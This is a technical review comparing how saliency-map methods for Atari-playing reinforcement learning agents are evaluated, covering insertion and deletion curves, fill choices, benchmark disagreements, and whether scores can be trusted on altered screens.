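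One likely reason is that some objects lower the Q-value. Suppose a black screen has a Q-value of 2, the pellets add 2 and a ghost subtracts 3, so the full screen has a Q-value of 1. Occlusion Sensitivity scores each object by how much the Q-value falls when it is removed, so the pellets get 2 and the ghost gets −3. The insertion test then restores the pellets first, and the Q-value goes from 2 to 4 to 1, for an area of 2.75. Noise Sensitivity uses half the square of each change. If we consider only this one action, and a blur has the same effect as removal, the ghost gets 4.5 and the pellets get 2. The test then restores the ghost first, and the Q-value goes from 2 to −1 to 1, for an area of 0.25.

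Noise Sensitivity gets a much lower area here even though its map correctly shows the ghost mattering more than the pellets. A map scores well on an insertion curve when it ranks helpful pixels first and harmful pixels last. That criterion is reasonable for a signed map, but it puts a map that shows only the size of each pixel's influence at a disadvantage. This probably explains part of why Noise Sensitivity stays so close to the random baseline in three of the games.

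The scaling also contributes, because it gives states with low real values a disproportionate effect on the average. A partial screen with a Q-value of 10 counts as 10 if the real value is 1, but as 0.2 if the real value is 50. Without the scaling, states with high values would have had a disproportionate effect instead.

The scores vary widely between states. In Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity averages 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2, and LIME with Felzenszwalb averages 2.83 with a standard deviation of 5.3. If the 1,000 states were independent, the gap of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.20, so it is no real evidence that Occlusion Sensitivity is better. Neighbouring states are alike, which makes the uncertainty larger. Comparing the methods state by state could make it smaller, but the benchmark doesn't report scores for individual states. The gap between either method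 and random maps is far too big to be chance. For someone looking at a single map, the spread matters more than the average, because a method that wins on average can still do badly on many states.

Breakout is an exception to this pattern. LIME scores best there on both outputs with a black fill, and LIME with SLIC comes first or second on all four scores, including those with random noise. Breakout also has the largest standard deviations, up to 9.7 with a black fill. Huber and colleagues don't explain the exception. Their tuning on Pac-Man may partly explain it, since settings that suit a maze may not work for a wall of bricks and a tiny ball.

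On the Q-value, Occlusion Sensitivity scores best in the two games that DQNs play badly, and LIME scores best in the two they play well. Two games of each kind are too few to tell whether the agent's skill has anything to do with this.

### Results with a random fill

| Random fill | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-value** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | **1.10** | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
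| Frostbite | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | **0.92** | 0.36 to 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | **−0.39** | −1.12 to −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.98 to **−0.48** | −2.21 |
| **Advantage** | | | | | | |
| Pac-Man | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | **−0.01** | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.24 | **0.40** |
| Space Invaders | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 to 0.87 | **0.89** |
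| Breakout | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | **0.85** | −0.70 to −0.05 | −0.76 |

The methods now score higher than random maps in only 21 of the 56 comparisons. Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA, the two best-scoring methods with a black fill, both score below random maps in Pac-Man and Frostbite, whichever output the curve tracks.

When the insertion curves track the advantage, random maps score highest in Frostbite and Space Invaders. They lead the best method by only 0.02 in each game, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2, so the two are effectively tied. Even a tie with random maps is a bad result, and SARFA does worse in Frostbite, scoring 0.20 against 0.40 for random maps.

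RISE has the best Q-value score in three games, so Huber and colleagues count it among the methods suited to the state value. I would put less weight on this than on their other findings, because RISE is clearly ahead of random maps only in Space Invaders and Breakout. It beats them by 0.04 in Frostbite, which is well within the error, and by 0.25 in Pac-Man.

### Matching the fill of the map to the fill of the test

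The tuning had already suggested that the colour of the patch caused this, so Huber and colleagues also ran Occlusion Sensitivity with a grey patch and SARFA with a blur, keeping every other setting the same. The table shows each method's results before and after the change, using the output that suits it best.

| | Occlusion, Q-value: black patch → grey patch | | SARFA, advantage: black patch → blur | |
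|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | **Random-fill test** | **Black-fill test** | **Random-fill test** | **Black-fill test** |
| Pac-Man | 0.54 → 2.98 | 3.08 → 0.32 | −0.74 → 1.12 | 1.70 → 0.23 |
| Frostbite | 0.56 → 3.54 | 5.65 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.73 | 1.22 → 0.30 |
| Space Invaders | −0.70 → 0.07 | 1.01 → 0.48 | 0.79 → 1.02 | 0.59 → 0.44 |
| Breakout | −0.72 → −0.83 | 3.16 → 1.99 | −0.92 → −0.40 | 0.53 → 0.21 |

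Changing the shade of the two-by-two patch to grey takes Occlusion Sensitivity from a poor Q-value score to the best of any method on the random-fill test in every game except Breakout. On the black-fill test, the same change drops it below random maps in all four games. The network and the scoring formula stay the same.

Grey and noise probably go together because they have the same average brightness. The grey is half the maximum pixel value, which is also the mean of uniform noise between 0 and 1, so a filter that sums over a neighbourhood of pixels will respond to the two in partly similar ways. The blur result is harder to explain, and Huber and colleagues call it surprising. Greydanus and colleagues chose blur so that the map would not depend on a patch colour, yet SARFA with blur also did better on the random-fill test and worse on the black-fill test.

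On the black-fill test, SARFA does not fall as close to the level of random maps as Occlusion Sensitivity does. The benchmark paper describes both as dropping to about that level, but SARFA with blur still scores 0.44 on the advantage in Space Invaders, compared with 0.13 for random maps and 0.29 for the best method other than SARFA. Scores depend on the saliency formula as well as the fill. Noise Sensitivity also blurs, but its advantage score on the random-fill test in Pac-Man is −0.03, compared with 1.12 for SARFA with blur.

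When the fills match, the results for Pac-Man and Frostbite are more stable. Occlusion Sensitivity has the best Q-value score and SARFA has the best advantage score under both fills. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence for preferring one method over another, but it covers only the two games that the agents play badly.

The combined score used to rank settings during tuning averages over the two fills, so it doesn't show this trade-off. On the full set of Pac-Man states, the black patch averages 1.81 on the Q-value and the grey patch averages 1.65. The two settings have nearly the same average but fail on opposite tests, and the search had to pick one of them.

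In the January 2021 draft of the benchmark, Huber and colleagues used only a black fill and reached a much simpler conclusion. They tracked the probability of the chosen action after a softmax and had not yet included SARFA. Occlusion Sensitivity with a black patch came first in all four games, and RISE came second. With a grey patch, Occlusion Sensitivity came last in three. They concluded that Occlusion Sensitivity suited these agents best if the patch was changed from grey to black. The later results show that this recommendation depended largely on the test's use of a black fill.

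### What each method can answer

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods shows, in general, which part of the screen was most relevant to the agent's decision. Each method tests something narrower, which depends on the fill and the output used. A black patch roughly deletes objects in Pac-Man, so SARFA with a black patch can be used to test which objects' presence affected the choice of action, and Occlusion Sensitivity with the same patch can be used to test which objects' presence affected the agent's estimate of how good its situation was. With a grey patch or a blur, the methods test something closer to where that particular disturbance would disrupt the network's output.

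In Pac-Man, for example, none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. The score is a good clue to the value of a state, but a player does not need it to choose a move.

This reading is plausible and agrees with the insertion results, but it is based only on looking at the maps. Under the game's rules a player doesn't need the score, but a network can still learn to respond to it. A direct test would be to change the score digits and see whether all the Q-values move by the same amount. If they did, SARFA's dark score display and Occlusion Sensitivity's bright one would both be correct.

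The 2022 benchmark paper recommends that researchers first decide which question they want to answer, then choose a method and perturbation that fit it, and search for settings systematically rather than by eye. For a DQN on a game with a black background, this advice suggests SARFA for questions about actions and Occlusion Sensitivity for questions about value. The advice is less helpful when nobody knows which perturbation is meaningful, as on a game with a busy background. RISE came closest to working across all four scores, but it was usually far behind SARFA or Occlusion Sensitivity when either had a fill that matched the test.

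The advice also leaves the test circular. Anyone who picks a black patch to study the effect of deleting objects will naturally test the map with a black fill, and the benchmark shows that such a map tends to score well on such a test. A good score then means that the map describes how the network responds to blacked-out pixels, which may not be how it uses those pixels in play. Two years later, Huber still listed better measures as future work and called for ones that reflect what is specific to reinforcement learning, since the existing scores change so much with implementation details.

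## Do later evaluations of game-playing agents give the same ranking?

No, a different method ranks first in each of three later evaluations and one earlier one, and in one of these the order of two methods depends on which curve is used. The rankings differ partly because the studies compared different methods, but some studies tested the same methods on the same game and still ranked them in opposite orders.

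### Insertion and deletion on PPO agents

The study by Zuo and colleagues is the closest match to the 2022 benchmark. They computed insertion and deletion curves for ready-made PPO agents on 1,000 states each from Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. They filled removed pixels with each game's background, which in Ms. Pac-Man is a constant blue. The curves track the probability of the chosen action, and the table gives the areas under them in percent. VisionMask is their own method, and Explainer is an older one that others designed for image classifiers. Both train a network to draw the maps.

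| | Enduro insertion | Enduro deletion | Seaquest insertion | Seaquest deletion | Ms. Pac-Man insertion | Ms. Pac-Man deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.0 | 36.3 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 37.7 | 32.7 |
| RISE | 39.1 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 8.1 | 45.7 | 26.2 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 33.3 | 34.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 39.1 |
| SARFA | 33.4 | 33.3 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Explainer | 33.1 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 59.2 | 19.6 |
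| VisionMask | **41.2** | **32.9** | **34.3** | **6.4** | **62.8** | **17.0** |

Among the four perturbation methods, RISE has the best insertion score and SARFA the best deletion score in every game. The gaps are large in Ms. Pac-Man. RISE scores 45.7 on insertion, compared with 15.6 for the next-best method, and SARFA scores 18.8 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 26.2.

The Ms. Pac-Man agent has nine actions, so with no preference it would give each a probability of 11.1%. Both of SARFA's areas are close to that. The agent loses its preference soon after SARFA's top pixels are removed and regains it only when most of the screen is restored. SARFA seems to find pixels that are necessary for the decision but not sufficient.

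This fits how the two methods work, since SARFA alters one small region at a time and RISE hides many at once. An invented example shows how this can produce the reversal. Suppose Pac-Man goes left, where there are ordinary pellets, a power pellet and a ghost, and suppose the probability of going left depends on what is visible:

| Visible objects | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
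| Pellets | 0.6 |
| Power pellet | 0.1 |
| Ghost | 0.1 |
| Pellets and power pellet | 0.9 |
| Pellets and ghost | 0.1 |
| Power pellet and ghost | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.9 |

Removing the power pellet from the full screen lowers the agent's output by 0.8, removing the pellets lowers it by 0.4, and removing the ghost doesn't change it. A method that removes one object at a time therefore ranks the power pellet first. RISE, with each object visible half the time, ranks the pellets first, giving them 0.625, the power pellet 0.6 and the ghost 0.4. Both maps describe the same agent correctly, but RISE's order has the better insertion area (0.67 against 0.50) and the other order has the better deletion area (0.23 against 0.37).

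The pattern doesn't hold for the DQN agents that Zuo and colleagues trained in the same study for the shooting game VizDoom and a driving simulator. SARFA scores better than RISE on insertion (17.4 to 14.5 in VizDoom and 25.6 to 22.1 in the driving simulator) and worse on deletion, though by only 0.4 points in the driving simulator. The games and fills changed along with the learning algorithm, so it isn't clear which of the three changes caused the difference.

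The comparison includes no random maps, so we can't tell whether SARFA's 15.6 beats an arbitrary order of pixels. The study also reports accuracy, which is how often the agent chooses the same action after the software multiplies the screen by the map and fills in the rest. RISE gets 92.6% in Ms. Pac-Man and SARFA gets 42.4%. But a map that gives every pixel the maximum score would get 100%, because it leaves the screen unchanged. RISE spreads its scores almost evenly over the screen, which probably accounts for much of its lead.

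### A map trained on something close to the test

VisionMask wins all six columns, but its training explains a good deal of this. For a screen s, an action a and a fill r, its network draws a map mₐ with values between 0 and 1 and builds a partial screen:

sₐ = s ⊙ mₐ + r ⊙ (1 − mₐ)

The training then adjusts the network to raise the agent's probability of the chosen action on that partial screen. A second term pushes the agent's action probabilities towards being equal on the opposite screen, where the fill covers the highlighted pixels. A third term controls the size of the highlighted area, because otherwise a map that highlighted the whole screen would satisfy the first two.

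The first term is very nearly what an insertion curve measures, and the second is close to what a deletion curve measures. The main difference is that the curves follow the whole ranking, while the training uses one partial screen per map. Zuo and colleagues tested on states held out from training, so VisionMask did not simply memorize its answers. However, it learned from the same agent, with the same fill r that appears in the formulas for the curves, while SARFA and RISE had no such training.

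Training on this kind of objective doesn't guarantee that a method will rank first. Explainer also learns its maps, but its insertion score in Enduro is the lowest of the six methods. Scores also depend on which terms the objective includes. On Super Mario Bros, adding the area term raised VisionMask's insertion score from 56.5% to 67.6%.

The fill matters about as much. On Super Mario Bros, changing the fill from black to the game's background raised VisionMask's insertion score by 15.8 points, nearly as much as its 18.6-point lead over Explainer. A blurred fill came second on insertion and last on deletion.

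*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) directly optimizes the insertion curve for image classifiers, then examines the hidden computation that produces the score. It treats a high area under that curve as evidence that the retained pixels are sufficient to drive the output along that particular sequence of altered images. VisionMask's scores likewise show only that its pixels control the agent's output under one fill, not that the agent relied on those pixels during play.

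### Gradient methods on Breakout and Pong

The 2022 benchmark tested only perturbation methods. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used DQN agents playing Breakout and Pong to compare SARFA and Noise Sensitivity with three methods that work backwards through the network's weights. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP combine similar calculations with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

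The study used four measures of faithfulness, each averaged over different numbers K of pixels:

- AIM blacks out the K highest-scored pixels and records how often the agent keeps its action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same with the K lowest-scored pixels, so higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the K highest-scored pixels and records the average size of the change in output. Higher is better.
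- PGU adds the noise to the K lowest-scored pixels, so lower is better.

AIM is essentially a deletion curve with a black fill that tracks which action the agent chooses instead of a probability. AUM's screens are the same as those in an insertion curve with a black fill, because blacking out the lowest-scored pixels leaves the highest-scored ones visible.

| | Breakout AIM | Breakout AUM | Breakout PGI | Breakout PGU | Pong AIM | Pong AUM | Pong PGI | Pong PGU |
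|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | **0.162** | 0.630 | 1.748 | **0.347** | **0.111** | 0.160 | 2.271 | **0.699** |
| GradientSHAP | 0.260 | **0.655** | 1.755 | 0.384 | 0.114 | 0.153 | **2.453** | 1.164 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | **1.812** | 0.364 | 0.128 | **0.169** | 2.213 | 0.770 |
| SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 1.225 | 0.991 | 0.147 | 0.148 | 2.375 | 1.500 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.258 | 0.387 | 1.370 | 0.621 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 2.346 | 1.077 |

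Gradient-based methods outperform SARFA and Noise Sensitivity in 39 of the 48 pairwise comparisons. The exceptions are on AIM in Breakout and on PGI and PGU in Pong.

SARFA's AIM and AUM scores are more worrying than its place in the ranking. In Pong they are 0.147 and 0.148, so the agent kept its action about equally often whether the test removed SARFA's most important pixels first or its least important ones. By this measure, SARFA's pixel ranking was no better than its reverse. Noise Sensitivity did about as badly in Pong. Even the best AUM score in that game, 0.169, is about what six equally likely actions would give by chance, so AUM is of little use for judging any method there.

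One rule of the comparison favoured the gradient methods. These methods can give negative scores, and it isn't obvious whether a strongly negative pixel is important. Xiong and colleagues ranked the pixels by both raw and absolute score, and reported whichever result was better. They describe the perturbation methods, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity, as producing only positive scores, which makes the two rankings identical, so only the gradient methods could benefit from the choice. The published scores don't show how much this helped.

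Second, PGI rewards something very close to a gradient. If the noise is small, independent for each pixel and has standard deviation σ, the expected change in output is approximately

σ · √(2/π) · √(Σ gᵢ²)

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and the sum runs over the K highest-scored pixels. The ranking that maximizes this is simply the size of the gradient. SARFA and Noise Sensitivity measure the effect of a much larger disturbance, so PGI may mark them down for being right about a different question. Neither point fully explains Breakout's AUM, where the gradient methods score at least 0.63 and SARFA scores 0.27.

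Gradient methods also don't always score best within XRL-Bench. In an online basketball game, where the agent receives a list of 520 numbers instead of an image, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity beat all three gradient methods on AUM, PGI and PGU.

### Measuring the game score

Helmboldt measured the game score, whereas the tests so far measure the network's outputs on a fixed set of screens. At every step of a Breakout episode, the software made a saliency map of the real screen, blacked out a certain percentage of the highest-scored pixels, and let the agent act on the altered screen. Helmboldt ran one full episode at each of several percentages, up to about 10%. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common way to measure fidelity in reinforcement learning is to remove the supposedly important features and check how far the agent's performance drops.

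Helmboldt used two agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN. The weak agent scored 38 points and the strong one scored 380. Only the strong agent received a signal when it lost a life during training. A saliency method did well if removing very few pixels cut the agent's score to 5% of its original level, which for the strong agent is about the score of random play.

The test covered eight methods. Vanilla gradients use the gradient of the output at each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the screen. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which makes its maps coarse, and Guided GradCAM combines GradCAM's maps with vanilla gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it. The other three were RISE and two versions of LIME.

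| Method | Weak agent, first below 5% | Strong agent, first below 5% | Strong agent, mostly stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Vanilla gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Guided GradCAM | 1.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Quickshift | never | 1.4% | 4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.0% | 4.6% | 8% |
| GradCAM | never | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | never | never | never |

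LRP clearly did best in Breakout. Hiding only about 35 of the 7,056 pixels, chosen using LRP, was enough to ruin the strong agent's game, and those pixels covered the ball and part of the paddle. This result is easy to believe because no one can play well without seeing the ball, but that also makes Breakout a fairly easy test for any method that finds the ball.

RISE and LIME removed bricks and left the ball and paddle visible, yet the agents still played very badly. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use those bricks as reference points. A black hole in the wall might also confuse the network. Helmboldt recommends using LRP and RISE together because they find different things.

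The order below LRP is much less certain. Helmboldt ranks the methods by the first percentage at which the score falls below 5%, but each percentage was tested with only one episode, so a single unlucky game can determine the result. For the weak agent, the score varied between 32% and 200% of normal with GradCAM, even though the same few rows at the top of the screen were always removed and those rows don't matter to play. The last column of the table uses a stricter rule, the percentage after which the score mostly stays low. Under that rule, GradCAM ranks ahead of RISE and vanilla gradients on the strong agent.

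### Reconstructing the action from the map

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether saliency maps contain enough information to work out what the agent did, instead of removing pixels to score the maps. For each screen feature, such as a pellet, they computed a score for every action and gave one vote to the action with the highest score. The reconstructed action is the one with the most votes, and agreement is the share of states in which it matches the DQN's choice.

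Distant objects should matter less, so one version counts only features within a certain reach of the agent. Another version weights each vote by exp(−r²), where r measures how hard the feature is to reach. If r is the number of steps, a pellet one step away counts as much as about twenty pellets two steps away.

| Game | Best agreement, limited reach | Method | Best agreement, weighted votes | Method |
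|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, object positions | 0.66 | Occlusion | 0.68 | Occlusion |
| Pac-Man, image | 0.37 | Occlusion | 0.31 | Occlusion |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | Gradient | 0.31 | SmoothGrad |
| Breakout | 0.46 | Occlusion | 0.33 | Occlusion |

Occlusion beat SARFA, Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods in every game except Space Invaders. Chen and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did worse because of its baseline, an input of zeros that has no clear meaning in a game.

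Agreement tests the voting rule as much as the map. In Pac-Man, the scores in the table count only votes from food, so a perfectly faithful map could give the wrong action when the agent is running away from a ghost. The results for images are low even though the researchers picked the reach that gave the highest agreement. Breakout has four actions, so guessing uniformly at random would give an agreement of 0.25.

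### Who wins where

| Evaluation | Agents and games | What it measures | Fill | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | DQN: Pac-Man, Frostbite, Space Invaders, Breakout | Q-value and advantage, insertion | Black or random noise | Black: Occlusion Sensitivity or LIME for Q-value, mostly SARFA for advantage. Noise: often RISE, sometimes random maps |
| Zuo and colleagues | PPO: Enduro, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man | Action probability, insertion and deletion | Game background | VisionMask; among perturbation methods, RISE for insertion and SARFA for deletion |
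| Xiong and colleagues | DQN: Breakout, Pong | Action kept; change in output | Black; added noise | DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP or Integrated Gradients |
| Helmboldt | Double DQN: Breakout | Game score, deletion | Black | LRP; RISE among perturbation methods |
| Chen and colleagues | DQN: Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Breakout | Agreement with reconstructed action | None in the scoring | Occlusion, except in Space Invaders |

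The results conflict most over SARFA and RISE in Ms. Pac-Man. SARFA won easily on the advantage in the 2022 benchmark with a black fill, but RISE won easily on insertion for the PPO agent tested by Zuo and colleagues. A likely cause is a mismatch between how SARFA altered the screen to make its maps and how the maps were tested. Zuo and colleagues used SARFA's original implementation, which blurs Atari screens, but tested it with a blue fill. In the 2022 benchmark, SARFA was almost level with RISE when it used a blur and was tested with a black fill. Such a mismatch could therefore remove SARFA's lead even if the agent stayed the same, but it wouldn't explain why RISE won by thirty points.

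A mismatch might also explain SARFA's poor AUM in Breakout, since XRL-Bench used each method's default settings and a black fill. The prediction gaps put SARFA at a further disadvantage because they track only the output for the target action, apparently its Q-value. A method therefore scores better if it finds pixels that shift all the Q-values together, and SARFA is designed to ignore those pixels.

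RISE and LIME also switch order in Breakout. LIME had higher Q-value scores in the 2022 benchmark with a black fill, while RISE did better in Helmboldt's test. But Helmboldt used 8,000 masks per map for RISE, while the 2022 benchmark used 1,000. Quickshift LIME also tied with RISE on the strong agent, so the results may not conflict much.

The evaluations disagree about gradient methods partly because they compared different sets of methods. In XRL-Bench, gradient methods beat two perturbation methods on images, but the benchmark didn't include plain occlusion, which won most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Gradient methods also vary too much to rank as a group, since both the best and the worst method in Helmboldt's test were gradient methods.

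Newer work explains such conflicts more than it resolves them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes a lack of systematic, quantitative analysis of agents' saliency maps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers the problem in general and finds that accepted definitions of faithfulness can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Of its three definitions, infidelity concerns how well the scores predict local changes in the output, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness correspond roughly to insertion and deletion.

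For Atari agents, we can't tell from the published scores whether the methods really differ or whether the gaps come from fill, output or tuning, because each study changed several of these at once. To tell, we would need to run one set of maps, from the same agents, through all of these tests.

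## Can pixel-removal scores be trusted when the altered screens never occur in play?

Pixel-removal scores can be trusted only in part, because they depend on how the network responds to screens it never saw in training. All the tests share this problem, so running one set of maps through every test would not solve it. A DQN learns Q-values for screens that come up in play, and nothing in its training determines what it should output for a Breakout screen that is two-thirds black or covered in random noise. If the Q-value falls when some pixels are removed, the network may have lost information it was using, or the new screen may be so odd that the network no longer works properly, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

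Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and most of the fall came from showing the network a kind of image it didn't know. (The split isn't exact, because the new networks may rely on different features from the old one.)

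A network's response to a blacked-out ball is a fact about the network, but people who use saliency maps want to know what the agent relies on in play. The objection that altered screens never occur in play also applies more strongly to insertion curves than to deletion curves. The first steps of a deletion curve use nearly normal screens, whereas most of a map's insertion score comes from the early steps, when the screen is least like normal play.

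### Signs of the problem in the Atari scores

The 2022 benchmark contains three possible signs of this, and they aren't equally good evidence.

The weakest evidence is that the agents sometimes gave a fully filled screen a higher value than the real one, which spoiled the attempt to rescale curves from 0 to 1. Even a network that handles filled screens sensibly might do this. Such a screen gives no information about the game, so the best estimate would be something like the average value over all states, which is higher than the real value whenever the agent is in a bad position.

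Negative areas on the Q-value curves are much better evidence. Huber and colleagues used the change in game score as the reward, and the score never goes down in these games, so no policy can expect a negative total. Yet in the main comparison, which used a random fill, the average Q-value area was negative for every method and for random maps in both Space Invaders and Breakout. In the follow-up runs with other patches, the only exception was Occlusion Sensitivity with a grey patch, at 0.07 in Space Invaders. The researchers trace the negative areas to agents that assign strongly negative values to fully filled screens. Those values cannot be correct estimates of future reward. Negative areas on the advantage curves are weaker evidence because they only mean that the agent would prefer another action on the partial screen.

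The advantage curves show how much noise changes the agent's outputs. In Space Invaders, the standard deviation of the area under the curve across states is 2.8 to 4.3 with a random fill and 0.2 to 0.4 with a black fill. In Breakout, it is 4.7 to 8.4 with a random fill and 0.2 to 1.4 with a black fill. The states and the agent are the same for both fills, so the noise accounts for the difference.

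Areas above 1 on the scaled Q-value curves are harder to interpret, partly because Huber and colleagues don't state the units of the horizontal axis. If the axis runs from 0 to 1, a network that gave every partial screen the same value as the real screen would get an area of 1. If it counts the 84 steps, the same network would get 84, and even the benchmark's highest average, 7.48, would mean that partial screens were worth less than a tenth of real ones. The 0-to-1 scale is a far more natural reading, but it is inferred from the size of the numbers. The earlier interpretation of 3.08 as "about three times the real value" depends on it.

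On that reading, an area above 1 can be reasonable when a map restores helpful objects before harmful ones such as ghosts. It is harder to defend for random maps in Breakout, which average 2.13 with a black fill, because they restore pixels evenly across the screen without favouring the helpful ones. The network apparently overvalues a thinly speckled wall of bricks, although a few states with very low real values could also raise the average.

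### Tomsett and colleagues' reliability checks

If the unfamiliarity of the altered screens affected every saliency map's score equally, the maps' rankings would stay the same. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether rankings stay consistent across different images, ways of filling in removed pixels, and measures. They borrowed their method from psychological testing, where a test that gives inconsistent results can't be measuring what it is meant to measure.

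They used one network, which classified small colour photographs with 86% accuracy, and made saliency maps for 10,000 test images with four gradient-based or propagation-based methods. They also ran an edge detector, whose output looks like a saliency map but doesn't depend on the network. They scored each map by removing up to 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels, either most important first or least important first, and recording the average drop in the network's output. They also scored it by the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the drop caused by removing that pixel alone. In both cases, they replaced the removed pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or a random colour.

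Three checks followed:

- Inter-rater reliability treats each image as a judge and asks whether the judges rank the saliency methods in the same order.
- Inter-method reliability asks whether the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Internal consistency asks whether different scores for the same maps agree.

The statistic for the first check is Krippendorff's alpha:

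α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D is the amount of disagreement between the judges' rankings. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are no more alike than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives alpha for the four real methods, with 100 pixels removed in the first two rows.

| Score | Mean-colour fill | Random-colour fill |
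|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation for single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, and it was that high only because the ranking included the edge detector, which scored badly on most images. A low alpha doesn't prove that a score is wrong, since a method could really be more faithful on some images than on others. But it does mean that a method's average score is a poor guide to its map of any particular image.

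The fill also changed which method scored best. When the most important pixels were removed first, a method that multiplies the gradient by the input scored best under the mean-colour fill, and DeepSHAP did under the random one. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best two under both fills, although it uses no information about the network.

The internal consistency results fit the off-distribution objection well. For DeepSHAP, the drop in the network's confidence from removing the most important pixels and the drop from removing the least important ones had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A good map should produce a large drop in the first case and a small one in the second, so the images on which DeepSHAP looks good by one score tend to be those on which it looks bad by the other. This is probably because the network's confidence falls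 quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one network on one dataset, and that the problems they found may not always occur. Huber and colleagues followed their advice to use several versions of a score but didn't publish alpha for their agents. Anyone with the scores for individual states could compute it.

### Retraining after removal

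Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a drop in its accuracy should reflect missing information. They tested 18 ways of making maps on three datasets and trained five networks for each altered dataset.

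Three basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than removing random pixels, on every dataset and at every percentage of pixels removed. All three had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random removal.

ROAR fixes the mismatch by changing the network, and Hooker and colleagues admit that the network they test is not the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the natural conclusion that ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset rather than how one particular network behaves. The difference matters even in the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. Each data point has 16 features:

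x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0

Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features carry the signal z, but all 16 share the noise η. A least-squares model uses the 12 signal-free features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. If a ranking puts those 12 first, removing them without retraining disrupts this calculation, and accuracy falls quickly. Hooker and colleagues count this as a false result, because a ranking that puts signal-free features first should be the worst possible one. The ranking does look bad under ROAR, where the model is retrained and accuracy doesn't fall until all 12 are gone. ROAR's result correctly reflects the lack of signal in those features, but the quick fall without retraining is also correct, because the original model does rely on them.

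The two networks would differ even more if they were agents, because a newly trained agent has a new policy that takes it to different states, where the old agent's maps may be useless. If the new agent's score falls, the cause could be missing information, worse exploration or bad luck in training.

One could avoid some of this by recording the old agent's screens and Q-values, then training a new network to predict those Q-values from the altered screens. That would keep both the states and the policy fixed. It would show whether the removed pixels held information about the old agent's decisions that the rest of the screen lacked, which is closer to showing whether the agent used those pixels but still not the same. Computing a million maps at the benchmark's limit of three seconds each would also take about 35 days on one graphics card.

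### Fills that are harder to detect

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose a saliency map of a Breakout agent always marks the ball, and the test replaces the marked pixels with grey. The retrained network could follow the grey patch as easily as it would have followed the ball, so a perfect map would get a poor score. A black patch on a black background would not reveal the ball's position.

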